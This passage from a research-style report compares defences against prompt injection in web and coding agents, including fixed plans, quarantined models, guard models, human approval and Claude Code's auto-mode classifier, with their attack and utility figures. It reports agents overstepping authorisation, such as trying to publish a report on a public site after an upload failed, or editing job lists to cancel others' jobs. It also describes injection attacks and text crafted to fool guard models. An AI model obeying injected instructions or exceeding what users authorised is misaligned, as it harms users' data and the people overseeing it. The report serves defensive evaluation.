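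A hostile review therefore can't make Baya open the account settings, because the program contains no such operation. The review can still change the result, for example by getting Baya to choose a counterfeit product, and Chow and colleagues exclude such manipulation from their guarantee. They also assume that error messages never repeat text from users. If the site returned an error that quoted a malicious username, the attacker's words would reach the coding model.

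Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. One used only the browser and the other could also use the API. The table shows how many of 581 WebArena tasks each completed.

| Model | Browser only | Browser and API | Baya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 59.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.9% | 70.7% | 78.5% |
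| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.0% | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Much of Baya's advantage over the less restricted agents comes from WebArena's forum site, where Baya completed 83% to 87% of tasks and the others completed less than half. On the remaining three sites, its average lead over the agent with the API falls from 11 percentage points to about 4, and with GPT-5.6 Luna it did about 6 points worse than that agent. One reason is that some tasks are easier in a browser. A person can reorder an item with one click, but through the API the program has to find the old order, create a cart, fill it, and supply the shipping and billing details.

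Baya also had advantages unrelated to security. Its models ran inside coding products such as Claude Code, where they could test and repair their programs, while the other agents called the models directly and had to stop after 30 steps. Baya used about twice as many tokens as the agent with the API. Writing plans in Python evidently accounts for a good part of Baya's result. An earlier version that wrote them in a fixed format averaged 66.9% across the four sites with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 82.4% for the final version.

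### What Baya's tests leave open

On WASP, none of the 84 attacks made Baya take a step towards the attacker's goal with any of the three models tested. On average, 25.5% of attacks made the browser-only agent take such a step, and 16.2% did so for the agent with the API. But the attacks achieved their full goal in only one of twelve combinations of agent, model and site, where two of 36 attacks (5.6%) succeeded. Because the attacks so rarely succeeded, these results are weak evidence of how much harm Baya prevents. A better reason to trust Baya is that its program can't acquire new steps.

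Baya also completed fewer of WASP's own harmless tasks on the forum. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of them, compared with 91.7% for the agent with the API and 100% for the browser-only agent.

An average task cost $0.70 and took 327 seconds with Baya, compared with $0.34 and 87 seconds for the agent with the API and $0.16 and 60 seconds for the browser-only agent. By the decision rule from the first section, a measure that raises utility can pay for itself even if no attacks occur. If the average extra fee of 35 cents applied to every model, choosing Baya over the agent with the API would pay off for tasks worth more than about $1.50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for those worth more than about $15 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

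This calculation leaves out four extra minutes of waiting and the work of preparing each site. GitLab's API alone has 1,028 operations, and somebody has to update the catalogue when the site changes. A company that runs the same tasks on three internal websites every day could spread the preparation work over thousands of runs and reuse old programs. The dinner agent would need a catalogue for whichever restaurant's site it found, so Baya has the same weakness as a domain allowlist.

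The choice of tasks also favours Baya. Chow and colleagues reasonably removed 42 single-site tasks as ambiguous or impossible, but they also left out all 31 tasks that involve more than one site. An earlier analysis by several of the same researchers found that a fixed program could handle 81% of WebArena's tasks alone and the other 19% with a model to interpret text. None required the agent to change its plan because of something it read, as "Find the email from my boss and do what it says" would, and Baya can't do such tasks by design. The 581 tasks therefore measure how well Baya performs within its limits, and a deployer still has to find out how much of their own work lies outside them. Chow and colleagues prefer step-by-step agents for fast-changing websites, open-ended exploration and tasks that span many sites.

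### Numbers and choices instead of text

Instead of fixing the whole plan, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the agent react to what it reads, but only through data that can't express an instruction. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the privileged model, which acts on them. Their shopping agent works like this:

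1. The privileged model searches the shop and opens a product page, without seeing the customer reviews.
2. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.
3. Software rejects anything that isn't a number in the agreed format.
4. The privileged model receives the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the page, and decides whether to buy.

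In the tests, a malicious review claimed that the product was a banned substance and ordered the agent to leave the page. The attack worked on the undefended agent in 31.7% of cases and never on the defended one. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can still make it return a false score, but a single false score has little effect on a median. The design also limits the length of lists, because an attacker could encode a sentence in a long enough series of numbers.

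The defence barely changed the shopping agent's utility, which was low both with it (22.4%) and without it (21.8%). The result is clearer for a scheduling agent that arranged meetings by email while the quarantined model converted the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots. With GPT-4o, 91.0% of 100 email exchanges ended in a meeting that suited both calendars, compared with 90.0% for an undefended agent. When the other person was malicious, the undefended agent leaked private calendar entries in 63.0% of exchanges and the defended agent in none.

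A coding agent that fixed bugs lost much more utility. Bug reports on public projects are untrusted because anyone can write one. The quarantined model read the report and returned a bug type from a list of about fifty, the relevant file and line numbers, and the role of each passage of code. A planning model that never saw the report drafted three possible repairs, and a quarantined judge returned the number of the best one. On 180 real bugs, with GPT-5.2, the defence cut attack success from 98.9% to zero, but utility fell by about a third, from 68.3% to 45.0%.

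The difference depends on how much of the necessary information fits the permitted types. A meeting time is already a choice from a list, so the scheduling agent loses almost nothing. A bug report explains in sentences what the software should do and what it does instead. "Incorrect default value, line 212" gives the location of the error but not the correct value, so the agent has to guess the intended behaviour from the code. The designer also has to predict which facts will matter. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs before settling on a format.

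By the same reasoning, comparing laptops by price, rating and stock should work well, but following a landlord's written directions for submitting a repair request should not, because each new direction would need a place in the format. The agent loses usefulness when it must act on free text itself, but little is lost if only the user has to understand the text. In Willison's original pattern, for example, the quarantined model can summarize an email and the privileged model can pass the summary on without reading it.

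### Pages that give necessary instructions

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because older benchmarks contain few of the helpful instructions found on real pages. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that every outside instruction in AgentDojo and the similar benchmark InjecAgent is malicious. A defence can therefore discard every instruction it meets in these benchmarks and lose almost no utility.

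Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks contains at least one outside instruction that the agent must follow. For example, a user asks the agent to make a purchase, and the bank replies that payments over $500 need a one-time code, which it has just sent by email. The agent has to find the code in the inbox and enter it. A program written from the original request would probably lack these steps. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

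The table lists benign utility, then attack success, for tool-using agents without a browser. GPT-4o is an old model on which the attacks are easy to see, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer.

| Defence | How it works | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% / 37.8% | 71.7% / 0.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% / 31.2% | 70.0% / 0.4% |
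| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with special characters | 55.0% / 27.6% | 68.3% / 0.4% |
| PromptGuard2 | Scans tool results for injections | 60.0% / 27.2% | 70.0% / 0.7% |
| PIGuard | Scans tool results for injections | 10.0% / 1.7% | 13.3% / 0.7% |
| ProtectAI | Scans tool results for injections | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% / 4.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
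| CaMeL | Fixes a program at the start | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% / 1.7% | 16.7% / 0.2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% / 0.8% | 28.3% / 0.2% |

With GPT-4o, every defence that cut attack success below 5% also lost at least 23 points of utility. In the simplest case, Tool Filter lost utility because it removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but that the agent later needed. DRIFT kept the most utility of the four designs that restrict the agent's actions, but it still depends on its first plan. A stronger model doesn't reliably help. GPT-5.1 completed 61.7% of the tasks without a defence but only 1.7% with DRIFT.

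CaMeL completed no task with any of the 12 models. Its fixed program explains much of this, but perhaps not all. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. AgentDyn's ban on asking the user for confirmation also matters. A deployed agent with a fixed plan could hand control back to the user when a page required a one-time code, as Chow and colleagues propose for Baya. The task would then interrupt the user instead of failing.

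CaMeL also has few successful attacks to prevent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resists 99.1% of the tested attacks without a defense, yet it removes all of the agent's utility. For a $10 task, if one task in 10,000 meets an attack, CaMeL would be worth using only if a successful attack cost at least about $8 million. But Li and colleagues consider their attacks weak against recent models. When they wrote new ones to suit AgentDyn's scenarios, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.9% to 3.0%, which lowers the threshold to about $2.4 million. Better attackers might lower it much further, since a fixed program would still refuse the steps they tried to add.

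### Letting the plan change within a budget

*Trident* (2026) describes a tool-using agent that limits how much untrusted text can change its plan. The planning model never receives the text. Instead, it sends a quarantined model questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and software counts the information in each answer toward a total limit. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among eight options uses three. With a total limit of ten bits, an attacker who controls the text can select among at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, courses of action, all of which must also comply with rules that an administrator wrote beforehand.

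Suppose a user asks the agent to handle the requests in a caterer's email, which include an invoice. The email can lead the agent to make a payment, but the account number has to come from the company's own list of suppliers. An attacker therefore can't redirect the money by writing in the email that the caterer's bank details have changed. The amount does come from the email, so an attacker could inflate it up to a limit that the administrator or the user has set.

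*Trident* reports that its system completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model, on a new 45-task benchmark. On average, this was more than any other defence tested, including CaMeL. No tested attack succeeded when doubtful actions needed a person's approval. Since the same researchers created the benchmark and the defence, a test on AgentDyn would be more convincing.

Even Trident can't protect a user whose request leaves all the details to the page. If the user says only "do what Jane's email says", no rule can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker added. If the user adds a sentence naming the sender, the subject and the account to pay from, the software can enforce those details.

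### Studies that report little loss

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that a much simpler defence is enough. Their "Sanitizer" is a language model that rewrites every tool result to remove anything that looks like an injection before the agent reads it. In tests with GPT-4o, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero, while benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. On τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, attack success fell from 56.1% to zero and utility rose from 51.7% to 59.1%. Adding a second model that removed private data from the agent's outgoing tool calls caused a larger drop in utility on AgentDojo, to 58.4%.

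The loss of nine points is uncertain because results varied by more than five points between runs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks where utility had dropped and blamed the Sanitizer for only two, attributing the rest to the agent's mistakes. But these benchmarks hardly test the case that concerns Li and colleagues, where the agent needs an instruction from outside to complete its task. Few AgentDojo tasks need one, and in τ-bench new instructions come mainly from the customer, whom the agent is supposed to trust. A test on tasks like AgentDyn's would be needed to show whether the Sanitizer leaves "enter the code we emailed you" in place.

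The Sanitizer was also less secure against better attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues started with standard injections, then disguised them as harmless information, and finally had a model refine them using feedback from the defence. On the part of AgentDojo that simulates a workplace chat service, these changes raised the attack success rate from zero to 30%.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests a more general assistant, OpenClaw, which has a browser, email, chat accounts and a command line, on a real virtual machine. The paper's defence has two layers. The first looks for suspicious phrases in incoming text, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero across 169 attacks.

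To measure the effect on ordinary work, Zhao and colleagues counted interrupted tool calls on PinchBench, a set of 123 harmless tasks. The rules sent 8 of 899 calls to review and blocked one. This low rate of interruption doesn't measure utility, and they don't report how many tasks the agent completed with or without the defence. If each interrupted call came from a different task and caused it to fail, utility would fall by 7 percentage points.

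Zhao and colleagues also wrote seven of the rules specifically for the resources that LivePI's attacks target, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, and many of PinchBench's tools fell outside those rules. An agent that managed a wallet would face more interruptions. PinchBench includes email and research, so some of its tasks may involve outside instructions, but they don't say how many. Their second layer might handle such tasks better than CaMeL does, because it checks the action regardless of where the idea came from. It would let the agent open an inbox for a one-time code if the rules allowed reading email.

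### Why the results don't form a ranking

The table lists the main results, starting with the figure before the defence was added. The third column shows whether the agent needed to follow instructions in outside content. Its entries are judgements, except those for AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Defence | Tasks and benchmark | Outside instructions needed | Model | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
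| Baya | Single-site web tasks, WebArena; attacks from WASP | No | Average of three | 66.7% → 77.8% | 16.2% → 0%, counting partial success |
| Restricted data types | Shopping, WebShop | No | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Restricted data types | Scheduling by email, custom test | Only proposed times | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Restricted data types | Fixing bugs, SWE-bench Lite | Yes, in the bug report | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
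| CaMeL | Office, banking, chat and travel tools, AgentDojo | In 6 of 97 tasks | GPT-4o | 83.0% → 53.6% | 57.7% → 0% |
| CaMeL | Shopping, GitHub and daily life, AgentDyn | In every task | GPT-4o | 53.3% → 0% | 37.8% → 0% |
| DRIFT | Shopping, GitHub and daily life, AgentDyn | In every task | GPT-4o | 53.3% → 30.0% | 37.8% → 0.8% |
| Sanitizer | Office, banking, chat and travel tools, AgentDojo | In 6 of 97 tasks | GPT-4o | 83.0% → 74.1% | 57.7% → 0% |
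| Sanitizer | Customer service, τ-bench | Mainly from the customer | GPT-4o | 51.7% → 59.1% | 56.1% → 0% |
| LivePI's two layers | General assistant, PinchBench; attacks from LivePI | Unknown | GPT-5.3-Codex | Not measured; 1% of calls interrupted | 27.2% → 0% |

The utility column doesn't show that Baya is the best defence and CaMeL the worst. CaMeL's two rows use the same model but differ from each other by more than most of the defences do. Baya has no result on AgentDyn, where its fixed program would run into the same one-time codes. Prismata, the defence that makes new decisions for each page, lowered utility by 3.3 points on WebArena, but with a much weaker agent and a different set of tasks, so even two results on WebArena aren't directly comparable.

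The attack figures are also hard to compare, because nearly every defence reduces attack success to zero on the attacks its designers chose. LivePI counts an attack as stopped when the call goes to a person for review, which assumes that the person refuses it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information the task needed, and that some checks failed an agent for sending one message too many. Correcting these errors raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, a bigger change than many defences cause. A similar correction to another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, cut attack success from about 70% to 9%.

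Comparing the two figures within a row is safer, as long as the deployer's tasks resemble the ones in that row. Collecting prices from the same three suppliers every morning resembles the WebArena tasks, so fixing the agent's plan in advance should make it only slightly less useful. Working through an inbox resembles the AgentDyn tasks, and the same design could keep the agent from doing most of its job.

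## Human approval and automatic checks in place of isolation

An agent that handles email has to read messages, act on some of them and send replies. Containment strict enough to make this safe would prevent most of that work, so many deployers leave the agent's access open and review its actions instead. They can then decide whether to allow each site, file or package when the agent tries to use it, without having to predict what a task will need.

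Human reviewers and automatic checks can make mistakes. They protect the user's mailbox only if they recognise every harmful page or action that comes up, whereas a logged-out session protects it even after an attacker has taken over the agent.

| Safeguard | Who or what decides | What a wrong decision exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The user, before an action | Whatever that action can reach |
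| Required watching | The user, who has to notice a problem and stop the agent | Whatever the agent does before the user reacts |
| Guard model | A model that scans each page for injections | Everything the agent can reach, if it obeys the page |
| Automatic action check | A model or program, before an action | Whatever that action can reach |

### Prompts and required watching in web agents

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, needs the user's approval for every action on some websites. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes two ways to give it. "Allow this action" covers a single action, so booking a table might take a dozen prompts. "Always allow actions on this site" ends the prompts for that site, but it also covers any action the agent later takes there because of an instruction injected into a customer review.

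OpenAI's products ask users to approve larger steps. ChatGPT's agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. In the desktop app that replaced Atlas, the user checks a website and approves access to it. This means fewer prompts, but the user decides before the agent has read anything on the site. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that the app's browser can download files, which Atlas's agent could not do. OpenAI describes Codex's Chrome extension as combining confirmations with lists of allowed and blocked sites, which are a form of containment.

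ChatGPT's agent also has a Watch Mode like the one in Atlas. In Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, a reporter asked Atlas to go through a week of emails and put the publicists' contact details into a spreadsheet. Atlas would work only while the reporter viewed the tab, which "kind of ruined the point" of delegating the task. At $60 an hour, ten minutes of watching costs $10, the full value of the task in the first section's invented example.

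Software can check that a tab is in view, but not that the user is paying attention to it. Even an attentive user may be too slow to stop an email from going out. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to be a user who watched carefully at all times.

### How carefully people review

Most of the data on human review comes from Claude Code, a coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode, which checks actions automatically. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

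The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they think about some decisions. But a user may reject a plan because they want something built differently, and that reason seldom applies to a single command.

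Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is stronger evidence. Each tester did a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

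Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which the tester and auto mode disagreed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, they would have only raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so those commands may have been harder for people to spot as well.

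The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue better than a lack of expertise, which would have kept their rate low from the start.

The test probably made people look less careful than they are at work, because their own files were not at risk and they knew the project less well than its developers would. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Even developers three times as attentive as the testers would have caught only 41% of the commands, less than half of auto mode's share.

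Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. Anthropic does not list the commands, and a classifier built around known kinds of dangerous action may do especially well on "clearly dangerous" ones. It also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

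Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was on the level of deleting production data. Users had chosen their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in their work and habits. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

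### How auto mode judges an action

By November 2026, Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic gives an example from its own offices of what the check is for. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode handles an action like this in several steps:

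1. Claude Code first applies fixed rules. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a further check. The user's narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a separate model, the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the pages and files it has read.
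3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, this time reasoning about it. It compares the action with more than twenty rules, such as those against destroying data or sending it outside, then considers exceptions and what the user authorised.
5. If the second decision is also to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block.

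Auto mode blocked the public upload and asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approvals, or stops if no user is present.

Withholding web pages from the classifier prevents injected instructions from reaching it directly. If a page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a certain address, the classifier receives only the attempt to send them, which the user never requested. Withholding the agent's explanations similarly prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. However, the classifier can't always check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made up its name.

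Another safeguard scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. An attack therefore has to get past this scan, make the agent follow it, and produce an action that the classifier labels as authorised. If it succeeds, the action runs with whatever access the agent has, whereas a sandbox would still limit the damage.

### The error rates reported in March 2026

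Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March 2026, testing harmless and dangerous actions separately. Auto mode's check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work with Claude Code. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The 17% is imprecise because it represents only about nine actions. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

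The two-stage design accepts more risk in return for fewer interruptions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions and start asking the user again. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through.

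Even a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless action adds up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, and 1,000 such actions lead to four wrong blocks on average. Each usually leads to one retry. Missed overreaching actions are rarer than wrong blocks but can do far more harm. Suppose an agent attempts one overreaching action in every 1,000 actions, and a developer's agents take 5,000 actions a week. They would make about five such attempts a week, with a 61% chance that the check misses at least one.

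Retries also raise the chance that a forbidden action gets through. An agent that keeps attempting the same action gets three tries before auto mode prompts the user. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, at least one try would succeed 43% of the time.

The errors are probably not independent. Anthropic found that the classifier usually recognised the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Misses are therefore likely to be concentrated in tasks with vague requests.

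*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 coding-agent requests of this kind, such as a request to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode missed 81.0% of 142 unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of 111 safe ones. With auto mode, the agent completed only 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% when the same model ran without any check.

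Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files there, so when the usual command was missing, the agent edited the list instead. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach it.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed in the later experiment with paid testers also doesn't show an improvement on 17%, because the March test used real cases of overreach and the later one used planted commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

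### Prompt injection with and without a check

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a sensitive data leak or financial fraud. Codex's Auto-review mode is the counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode.

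The last column applies the decision rule from the first section to the invented example in which containment costs $1 of lost work per task and one task in 10,000 involves an attack. It assumes that containment stops every attack.

| Model and mode | Attack success rate | Containment pays if a successful attack costs more than about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | No amount is enough |
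| Latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average | $11 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% | $170,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% | $53,000 |

As the first section noted, the case for containment is weaker when a model resists attacks unaided, and the same applies to automatic checks. The latest Claude models resisted 99.91% of these attacks unaided, so auto mode gives them little extra protection. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review prevents about 13 successful attacks in every 100 attempts.

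The thresholds' reliability depends on the attacks they are based on. The scenarios' attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. A real attacker could refine an attack on Opus 5 until it worked. Running each scenario ten times doesn't test for this, because each run repeats the same attack. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with about 4% of such attacks working.

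Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says beats Opus 5 in auto mode 80% of the time. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agrees with his conclusion that agents facing such attackers need a sandbox. If every attacker succeeded that often, containment in the invented example would pay once a successful attack cost more than $12,500. Rehberger's attack doesn't rely on the model obeying a hidden instruction, so it doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but a deployer cares about the loss however the attacker causes it.

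In another commissioned test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to measure how well the classifier catches attacks without relying on the agent's own resistance. After Anthropic improved the classifier using some of the successful attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

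The comparison between Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol also has limits. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The results therefore reflect the models and their action checks better than the web agents people use. GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable on tasks where it operated a browser through screenshots than on those where tools returned text.

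In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Guard models that scan web pages

*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that checks what a web agent reads instead of what it does. The guard receives the user's request, a screenshot and the page's text while the agent is choosing its next action. The action goes ahead unless the guard flags an injection, in which case the user can approve the action or end the task.

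In tests on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and the BBC, the larger version of WebAgentGuard reduced attack success against an agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro from at least 84% to zero. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, found that 7.7% of attacks through a messaging service and 8.9% of those through email still succeeded against the same agent with WebAgentGuard in place. The paper's new guard, also called WARD, stopped every attack through both channels.

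They also measured how much each guard disrupted 802 harmless WebArena tasks. The table gives the share of steps the guard wrongly flagged, then the drop in task success in percentage points. Each guard comes in two sizes.

| Guard | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, smaller | 7.17% / 5.91 | 5.27% / 6.51 | 5.05% / 9.00 |
| WebAgentGuard, larger | 13.12% / 7.88 | 11.55% / 9.76 | 13.62% / 11.47 |
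| WARD, smaller | 0.26% / 0.37 | 0.20% / 0.25 | 0.35% / 0.37 |
| WARD, larger | 0.25% / 0.25 | 0.22% / 0.38 | 0.24% / 0.37 |

The larger WebAgentGuard reduced task success most for Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the three models, perhaps because a stronger agent has more successes to lose. Its success rate fell by 11.47 percentage points. If completing a task is worth $10, that is an average loss of about $1.15 per attempt, compared with less than 4 cents for the larger WARD.

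With GPT-4o, the losses were greatest on the forum site. The larger WebAgentGuard wrongly flagged 19.55% of steps there, and the agent's score fell by 16.28 points, compared with 6.20% and 3.91 points on the map site. Forum posts often contain instructions meant for other readers, which can look like an injection. WARD's training data include many harmless pages with added text, which may be why it flags so few of them.

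Guard models read the attacker's text, so an attacker can include text aimed at the guard. When Cao and colleagues added such text to the code of malicious pages in their main test set, the larger WebAgentGuard model caught 22.9% of the pages, down from 85.2%. WARD, which they had trained on similar tricks, caught all of the pages. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem because it never receives the page.

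Good results on fixed attacks are also weak evidence of how a guard will handle attackers who adapt. PromptArmor, an earlier guard, detected 98.8% of WASP's attacks. But in text tasks such as answering questions, when a model kept rewriting injections in response to the guard, attacks succeeded in 92% of cases. WARD held the rate to about 3%. In a separate test on web pages, with up to ten attempts per case, attackers got past WARD in 3% to 6% of cases, depending on its size. This test generated attacks by the same method as WARD's training, which may have helped WARD.

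A guard doesn't have to slow the agent down if it finishes before the agent has chosen its next action. WARD took about 2.3 seconds per step, less than any of the agents tested. Chen and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for the larger version of WebAgentGuard, but Cao and colleagues measured 10 seconds, about twice as long as an agent running GPT-4o needed.

Users can undo some of the loss from false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that the larger WebAgentGuard slightly lowered task success on WebArena's shopping and map sites, with a bigger drop on the shopping site, where tasks were longer. They then simulated a user who let the agent continue by confirming that a page was harmless the first time the guard flagged it. This single confirmation recovered part of the lost task success.

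But the simulated user was always right, because all the pages were harmless. A real user would have to tell false alarms from attacks. The WebArena tasks averaged about 9.5 steps with GPT-4o, so if false alarms were independent from step to step, the larger WebAgentGuard would raise at least one false alarm in about 74% of tasks, and the larger WARD in about 2%. If one task in 10,000 contained an attack, WebAgentGuard's user would face false alarms in roughly 7,400 tasks for every task with a real attack, and WARD's user in about 230. False alarms probably cluster on certain pages, which would lower both numbers, but users would still have good reason to expect the next warning to be false.

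## How users and organisations configure their agents

Users who expect warnings to be false can often turn them off, unless an administrator in their organisation has locked that setting. The company that ships the agent chooses the defaults, and users decide whatever the administrator hasn't locked. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people set up its coding agent, Claude Code, but no company appears to have done the same for a web agent. Most of the evidence on individual users therefore comes from programmers.

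### How often Claude Code users skip prompts

Anthropic's figures are for June 2026. The first counts rules that users had saved in their settings, and the other two mainly measure what users did. A shell command is an instruction to the operating system, such as to delete a file or run a program.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
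| Had bypassed all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | "Users", with no further definition |
| Started with all prompts bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for something as harmless as listing the files in a folder. The 25% is a share of sessions, so someone who starts twenty a day affects it twenty times as much as someone who starts one. The share of users who work this way may not be a quarter.

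The rules created by the 49.5% also vary a lot in how much they allow. A rule that allows one project's tests saves a few clicks and exposes little. A rule that allows any Python command lets the agent write and run its own programs, which gives it nearly all the powers of the user's account. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and "another 43%" have rules for Python, Node or similar programs that have the same effect, but it doesn't say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, 48% of users had such a broad rule, or 97% of those who had created any rule. If they are shares of the people with rules, the figure is about 24% of users.

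Under the first reading, almost nobody has only narrow rules. This seems surprising but is possible, because a user with thirty narrow rules and one for Python would count as having a broad rule. Anthropic adds that "that share" was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but it is unclear which share it means.

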